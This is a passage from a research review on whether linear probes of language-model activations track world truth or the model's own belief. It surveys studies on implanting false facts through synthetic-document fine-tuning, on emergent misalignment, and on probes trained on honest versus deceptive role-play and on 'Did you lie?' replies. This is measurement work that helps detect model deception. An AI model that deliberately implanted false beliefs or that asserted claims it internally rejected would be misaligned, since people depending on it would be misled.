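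On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether its answers would be right. On factual questions, Gemma's own probe predicted its success better than probes on other models did, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so an outside probe can do well by detecting whether its own source model knows the answer. The lack of a consistent advantage could mean that the models have no private information about whether they will be right, but it could also result from this agreement between models.

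To remove this help, Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. They kept the probes trained on all questions. The two models' labels are exact opposites on this subset, so an outside probe retrained on it could have predicted one model's failure from the other's success.

On these questions, probes on the model's own activations did better than the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe and a perfect score. They had no such advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in early layers and appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, which would make sense if it came from retrieving stored facts.

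The scores themselves were much lower on this subset. In a version of the experiment that added a 32-billion-parameter model as another outside source, the published differences imply these AUROCs for predicting Gemma's success on TriviaQA, averaged over layers:

| Questions | Probe on Gemma's activations | Best outside probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Only those where the models differ | 0.53 | 0.50 |

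Most of the probe's apparent success therefore comes from questions that are easy or hard for both models. Another experiment suggests that familiarity is one source of this success. When the models were given only the names and nouns from each factual question, new probes achieved 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing, depending on the dataset.

The small difference on the subset is evidence that models have some private knowledge about which facts they can recall, but the subset probably exaggerates how useful this knowledge is. By construction, the first model got the answer wrong whenever the outside model knows it. Any signal about the outside model's knowledge is therefore misleading on the subset, although it usually helps on ordinary questions.

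Scoring only the disagreements between models tests whether the probe depends on what this model knows, while scoring only known facts tests how well the probe does when the model's ignorance can't cause errors. Ideally, a study that claims to read a model's own knowledge should report both, but the first score needs enough disagreements. TriviaQA had 1,588 to 2,320 for each pair of models, but one of the mathematics sets had only 142 to 216.

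### What to report

A result is much easier to interpret if the researcher reports the following:

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model tested, the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, and the rule for passing |
| Share removed | The number and percentage of examples removed, separately for true and false statements or right and wrong answers |
| Score for each group | Accuracy or AUROC on known, unknown and misbelieved facts, with the number of examples and a margin of error |
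| Score on the full set | The same probe at the same threshold, with nothing removed |

The table below shows why the overall score isn't enough. It compares the outputs of two hypothetical probes with world labels for 2,000 statements from the running example.

| Group | Statements | Accuracy of probe A | Accuracy of probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1,400 | 100% | 90% |
| Unknown | 400 | 50% | 65% |
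| Misbelieved | 200 | 0% | 40% |
| All | 2,000 | 80% | 80% |

Probe A is the perfect belief probe. Probe B is right more often than chance on unknown statements, so it must be using something other than the model's knowledge of those facts, such as how plausible they sound. A would look better on a test set of only known statements, and B would look better on one of only unknown statements.

These differences are more reliable when each group has more examples. With 400 unknown statements, a score of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so it is clearly better than guessing. With 30 statements, the margin would be 17 points, and the result could be chance. Misbelieved facts are usually the smallest group, so the researcher may need to seek out more of them.

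The share removed can vary a lot between datasets, even with the same model and test. By the six-answer test that Simhi and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B knew 66% of the facts in TriviaQA but only 31% of those in Natural Questions. Researchers should also report how they handled the few questions that the model answered inconsistently.

The share of pairs that pass a filter can also show that the filter is weak. For a separate dataset about flattery, Wu and Wei kept 71,708 pairs in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model judged both the true and the false statement correctly. If they tested every pair in their truth dataset, about 12% passed. A model that guessed independently on each statement would get both right 25% of the time, so many of the pairs they kept could be lucky guesses. Reporting the rule, the model and the count is good practice because it lets readers check the filter.

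Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough for the groups to become fairly stable in tests that use them. They recommend plotting how the groups change as rewordings are added. More attempts can only move errors out of their never-corrected group, so its size is an upper limit on how many facts the model can't produce.

Studies of a model's own answers also need to report how the researcher counted replies such as "I don't know" and which correct answers each group of errors was compared with. If every group is compared with the same correct answers, readers can weight each group's AUROC by the share of errors they expect from that group in their own setting. For example, a company whose users mostly ask about famous people could give the AUROC on associated errors more weight than it would have in a test set full of obscure names.

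## Checking whether the trained probe follows truth or belief

A probe that scores well on facts the model knows may be following either the truth or the model's belief. Knowledge filtering keeps only facts on which the world label and the belief label agree, so it removes label noise but also every case where truth and belief differ. The test set should therefore include facts the model is wrong about, even when researchers keep them out of training.

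### Separating truth from belief in a probe's score

Let $t$ be 1 if a statement is true in the world and 0 if it is false. Let $b$ be 1 if the model believes the statement and 0 if the model disbelieves it. Suppose a probe's score depends on both:

$$\text{score} = c + \alpha t + \beta b$$

A pure truth probe has $\beta = 0$, and a pure belief probe has $\alpha = 0$. Now take the average score of the true statements minus that of the false ones, separately for known and misbelieved facts:

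$$G_{\text{known}} = \alpha + \beta, \qquad G_{\text{misbelieved}} = \alpha - \beta$$

Known facts determine only the sum. A truth probe with $\alpha = 4$ and a belief probe with $\beta = 4$ give every known statement the same score, and collecting more known statements won't help to choose between them. With both gaps, a researcher can solve for the two effects:

$$\alpha = \frac{G_{\text{known}} + G_{\text{misbelieved}}}{2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{G_{\text{known}} - G_{\text{misbelieved}}}{2}$$

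If the gap is 4 on known facts and −2 on misbelieved ones, then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, so belief affects the score three times as much as truth does. Unknown facts provide a check because the model has no belief about them, so the gap between true and false statements about them should equal $\alpha$, which is 1 here.

The estimate depends on correctly identifying the facts that the model misbelieves. In one of the earlier examples, a quarter of the apparent false beliefs were guesses, which would change the measured gap from −2 to −1.25 and lower the estimate of $\beta$ from 3 to 2.6. Plausibility causes the opposite error. Models tend to believe falsehoods that sound right, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", so a plausibility probe would score these falsehoods highly and look like a belief probe. A good control is a plausible falsehood that the model rejects. If a model knows that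 Canberra is the capital of Australia, a belief probe should give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a low score, while a plausibility probe may not.

A large $\alpha$ also needs explaining, because a probe can't read the right answer from the activations of a model that has only the wrong one. Either the model had stored the right answer and the knowledge test missed it, or the probe has learned a cue, such as the rule in the earlier example that famous quotations are usually misattributed. Testing the probe on other topics helps to distinguish these explanations, because a cue about quotations won't help it classify medical claims.

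Natural false beliefs are scarce and hard to verify, so most experiments create a disagreement between truth and belief in some other way.

### When the probe and the model's answer disagree

The easiest disagreement to find is one where the model answers wrongly but the probe picks the right answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined such cases in *Cognitive Dissonance* and found that the best explanation was rarely that the model knew the truth and gave a different answer. They studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old models by current standards.

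One study compared the probability a model gave to each of two answers with the output of a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers. It sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe each were. In what the study calls confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. The probe can then be more accurate just because its confidence better matches its chance of being right. In heterogeneity, the model is more accurate on some questions and the probe on others. The study uses "deception" only for cases where both are confident and only the probe is right, though it doesn't claim that the model intends to deceive anyone.

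Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets and common on the third, CREAK, a collection of true and false claims. On CREAK, GPT-J's own answers were 50.4% accurate, close to guessing, while the probe was 71.0% accurate. The prompt may have failed to get the model to use what it knew, and Liu and colleagues expect that a better prompt would change the pattern substantially. The probe also made many errors on this dataset.

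The probe also has the advantage of being trained on labeled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it was more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on the third dataset. The model's answers also contained information that the probe's did not. For GPT-J, averaging the two raised accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, from 88.6% with the probe alone.

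If the probe is right when the model's answer is wrong, that is therefore weak evidence of hidden belief. Stronger evidence would be another behavior that depends on whether the model takes the answer to be true.

### Wrong answers that the model can recognise

Yang and Jia used retraction for this purpose. A model retracts when it gives an answer and then immediately takes it back unprompted. The wrong answers in the test were ones the model contradicted when it answered follow-up questions, as in the earlier Hillary Clinton example, so it had the information it needed to retract them.

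Yang and Jia trained a probe at each layer using data unrelated to retraction. The data consisted of 2,400 answers to trivia and science questions. Half were correct, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the incorrect half. The answers were labeled by world truth, and the paper doesn't describe any filtering by what the probed model knew.

They then showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 601 right and 601 wrong answers to questions about people's professions and birthplaces, and let it continue writing after each one. It retracted 155 of the wrong answers and 17 of the right ones. From the middle layers onwards, the probe was much better at predicting which answers the model would retract than which were right. The same pattern appeared in similar-sized models from two other families and, less strongly, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The model's uncertainty doesn't seem to explain this, since three measures of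 it predicted retraction with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.53.

A probe trained on world labels followed something closer to the model's judgment at the moment of answering, which can differ from what the model has stored. The experiment separates that judgment from stored knowledge, but it doesn't separate stored knowledge from truth, because it used follow-up questions to keep only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong.

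The choice of correct answers may have exaggerated the result. The models answered so few of these questions correctly that Yang and Jia added correct answers from a database. A model may assign such an answer a lower probability than its own wrong one, and a probe that partly tracks likelihood would then score the wrong answer higher. A separate probe trained on correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of question was 82% accurate, so the activations did contain usable information about correctness. That probe may have detected stored knowledge that the first probe missed, or it may have used a cue that works only for these questions.

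#### Changing what the model treats as wrong

To test whether the model uses the direction, Yang and Jia computed the mean-difference direction for the trivia data and added or subtracted a multiple of it at the last token of each new answer. The table gives the results for Llama, calculated from the recall and precision they report.

| Change to the activation | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
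|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% |
| Towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Towards "right" | 0.7% | 0% |

The model retracted right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, so the direction influences which answers the model treats as wrong, whether or not they are. This meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion for belief.

The direction might instead control whether the model keeps writing, since a model that stops after its answer can't retract it. Without the push towards "wrong", Llama stopped right after the answer 74% of the time, and with it, only 0.2%. But when Yang and Jia added the word "is" after every answer to make the model continue, the push still raised retraction of wrong answers from 57% to 97%.

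The same direction also worked in mathematics. In 188 faulty solutions to word problems, pushing the model towards "wrong" around the first mistake led to a correct final answer 38% of the time, versus 18% when pushing it towards "right". Part of the improvement evidently comes from disturbing the solution at all, but the direction of the push also matters.

In another experiment, Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to add "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" to examples of this kind. On new questions, the fine-tuned model retracted 85% of wrong answers, and the original probes became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The world labels of the answers hadn't changed, so the improvement suggests that the model's judgments had moved closer to the truth and that the probes followed those judgments.

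### False facts implanted by training

A researcher can also create the false belief, which removes any doubt about when and how the model acquired it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract. Others, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, contradicted basic knowledge.

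They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was the most convincing of 20 system prompts. The second, mechanistic editing, changed selected weights that link a subject to an attribute. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model on 40,000 artificial articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if the fact were true, along with ordinary web text.

After each change, Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic probe on simple true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to the implanted falsehood and the true claim it replaced. They counted a reversal if the probe classified the falsehood as true and the true claim as false.

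| Method | Probe's verdict on the implanted fact | What the model does under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually reversed, except for the most obvious falsehoods | Often abandons the fact |
| Mechanistic editing | No comparable success reported | Usually gives way |
| Synthetic documents | Usually reversed, except for the most obvious falsehoods | Usually keeps defending the fact |

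A probe for world truth would have kept classifying these claims as false. The reversals after document training are some of the best evidence that a probe trained on easy, world-labeled facts can follow a model's belief when that belief differs from the truth. The models also used these claims in other tasks. One model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F used that temperature when it wrote code for an oven.

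The reversals after prompting are harder to interpret because the models often dropped these facts when another model argued with them. The probe may therefore have been tracking what the prompt supported rather than a settled belief. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer according to what they actually believed. The probe's verdicts then reversed less often, and the drop was larger for prompted facts than for facts learned from documents. Researchers who want a probe to measure settled beliefs should therefore test it in contexts that give the model a reason to doubt the prompt.

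#### Adding false beliefs to the training data

A second experiment shows what can happen when the training set includes misbelieved facts labeled by world truth. Slocum and colleagues used documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact.

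The probe now classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, which made it a better truth probe by the usual measure. The exceptions were the most plausible falsehoods: all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before then.

But the probe may have succeeded by detecting how the model learned the facts. Slocum and colleagues broke down a probe of this kind with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as combinations of simpler features. Some of the features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, and others to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, which would explain why unusualness was a useful cue. The implanted true facts were meant to stop the probe from relying on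 traces of the synthetic documents. Without these facts, it detected more of the falsehoods.

Most of a model's false beliefs come from ordinary text, where a cue about synthetic documents wouldn't help the probe. A researcher who trains the probe on misbelieved facts with world labels therefore needs to test it on false beliefs from a different source than those used in training.

### Beliefs that belong to a role

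Role-play produces false statements with less change to the model. A model playing Darwin in 1882 may assert that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines whether truth probes score such claims as true. It covers ten historical figures and five general types of people from the past.

For each person, the researchers wrote 120 falsehoods that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so world truth can't explain a difference in their probe scores. The researchers scaled the scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. They also had the model assert each claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked a separate question whose answer depended on the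 claim.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character and then on the model's own reflections in that role. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, makes the model harmful on unrelated topics.

| Training | Change in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
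|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row matches what a belief probe should show when a model is only acting. The model took on the character in 98% of identity checks, but it seldom stood by the character's false claims, and their scores barely moved. If the probe followed what the character would say, the scores should have moved much further. The scores also helped somewhat to predict which claims the model would defend. It defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

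The columns in the last row aren't directly comparable. The probe score covers claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, while the other two columns cover 13 categories of claim. An endorsement also expresses a value as much as a factual belief, so a shift in its score towards "true" may mean something different than it would for a purely factual claim.

These results seem to conflict with the reversals that Slocum and colleagues got from prompts alone. A likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues used prompts to argue for a particular fact, while the role-play prompts described a person and left the model to infer what that person would think. Where the statements appeared probably doesn't explain the difference, because the role-play results changed little when the researchers moved the statements from the user's message to the model's reply.

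The probe may measure more than belief. After the model was trained on in-character answers, the falsehoods that the historical figures would have believed scored 0.43 on average. This was a rise of 0.05, so they had scored about 0.38 before the model took on any role. They may have started so high because they sound more plausible than the simple falsehoods that define 0 on the scale.

Training can also rotate the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each retrained model. In the Llama model with emergent misalignment, the cosine between the old and new directions was only about 0.58. The choice of probe can change the conclusion. After Open Character Training, a new probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the historical figure would have rejected, but the original probe didn't. The model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, which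 supports the new probe's result.

### Correlates of truth that survive the filter

Even a probe that passes these tests may follow something other than truth or belief. von Klinski and colleagues show this with facts that the models know. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently says in its usual assistant role, when it has no reason to lie. They dropped every question on which this differed from the truth, so their tests can show whether a probe follows some third property, but can't separate truth from default belief.

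The main dataset has 1,486 questions for 15 characters whose views contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, an astronomer who puts the Earth at the center of the universe and a wizard. Three models answered each question once as the default assistant and once in character. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but a probe could do this by detecting the prompt, because each true answer followed the assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt. The true answer was also the more likely text in 83% of pairs on average.

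von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built the three tests described earlier, in which the false answer was more likely, matched a character's private belief or followed a formatting instruction. In the formatting test, for example, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

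| Training data | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character prompt | False answer is likelier | False answer matches a character's belief | False answer follows the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
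| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple statements in chat format, with forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second and last rows are the most useful comparison. Both probes were trained on simple facts that the model very likely knows. The last probe was also trained on questions where a system prompt required the wrong answer, such as "No" when the right answer was "Yes". These examples included both answers, and the right one was labeled honest even though it broke the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues got nearly identical results when they used only the city and translation facts from the earlier probe. The model's knowledge of the facts was the same, so the improvement came from how they arranged them.

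Knowledge filtering would not have fixed the earlier probe. In ordinary training data, a true answer is also the likely answer and the one that complies with what the user wants. Removing facts the model doesn't know leaves these correlations in place, so a probe can still learn likelihood or compliance instead of truth, which is the problem Levinstein and Herrmann raised.

The perfect score on the formatting test is limited evidence, because the added examples taught the probe to ignore instructions. The rise from 0.89 to 0.98 on the character data is better evidence, since the two kinds of data look quite different. But the new probe was weaker for some characters. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC for the wizard was only 0.69 when both answers followed the character prompt.

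The "Did you lie?" probe's score depended heavily on the context. Its AUROC was 0.99 when both answers came after the default assistant prompt, but 0.33 when they came after the character prompt. The answers were the same, so a probe for world truth or default belief should have scored about the same both times. On Gemma 4 31B, this kind of probe passed all three additional tests with AUROCs of 0.99 or higher but scored 0.17 on the character data. von Klinski and colleagues infer that other correlates of truth probably remain to be found.

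Probes trained on the same data can also pass on one model and fail on another. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies scored 0.03 on the formatting test for Llama, 0.99 for Gemma 3 and 0.36 for Gemma 4. Researchers should therefore repeat these tests for each model they probe.

### What each result would count for

A researcher can run these tests on the same probe and compare the pattern of results with the table below.

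| Test | Evidence for truth | Evidence for belief | Evidence for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbelieved facts, scored against world labels | AUROC near 1 on several unrelated topics | AUROC near 0, with low scores for tempting falsehoods that the model rejects | AUROC near 0.5, or high scores for anything plausible |
| Wrong answers that the model can recognise | All of them score low | Mainly the ones that the model retracts score low, and changing the direction changes retraction | The score predicts neither correctness nor retraction |
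| Implanted false facts | They still score as false | They score as true only if the model defends them and reasons from them | The score depends on the wording of the prompt or traces of the training documents |
| Role-play | Scores are the same in and out of character | Scores move only when the model becomes committed to the character's claims | Scores follow whatever the character would say |
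| True answers that are unlikely or break an instruction | They score higher than the false answers | The same, if the model knows the facts | The likelier or more compliant answer scores higher |

The last test can rule out other explanations but can't distinguish truth from belief. It makes sense to run it first, because a probe that tracks likelihood or compliance can look like a belief probe in the other tests. When the model plays a character, the character's false claims are both likely and compliant, so such a probe would score them highly even if the model didn't believe them.

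"Belief" can also mean different things in different rows. The retraction test measures the model's judgment at the moment of answering, which may contradict what it says when asked directly. The implanted-fact and role-play tests measure something more lasting, if the researcher also checks whether the model defends the claim and uses it elsewhere. A probe could follow the momentary judgment but not the lasting one. Someone who wants to know what a model would say on reflection should give more weight to the tests that challenge the model's claim.

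Tests on the model's own answers also need a control for recall. Cheang and colleagues argue that activations reflect whether the model recalled information about the subject, not whether the answer is true. A model recalls information both when it answers correctly and when it repeats a false belief, so a recall probe would give both answers high scores, just as a belief probe would. To tell the two probes apart, the researcher can compare scores for two statements about the same familiar subject, one that the model accepts and one that it rejects, because only a belief probe should score them differently.
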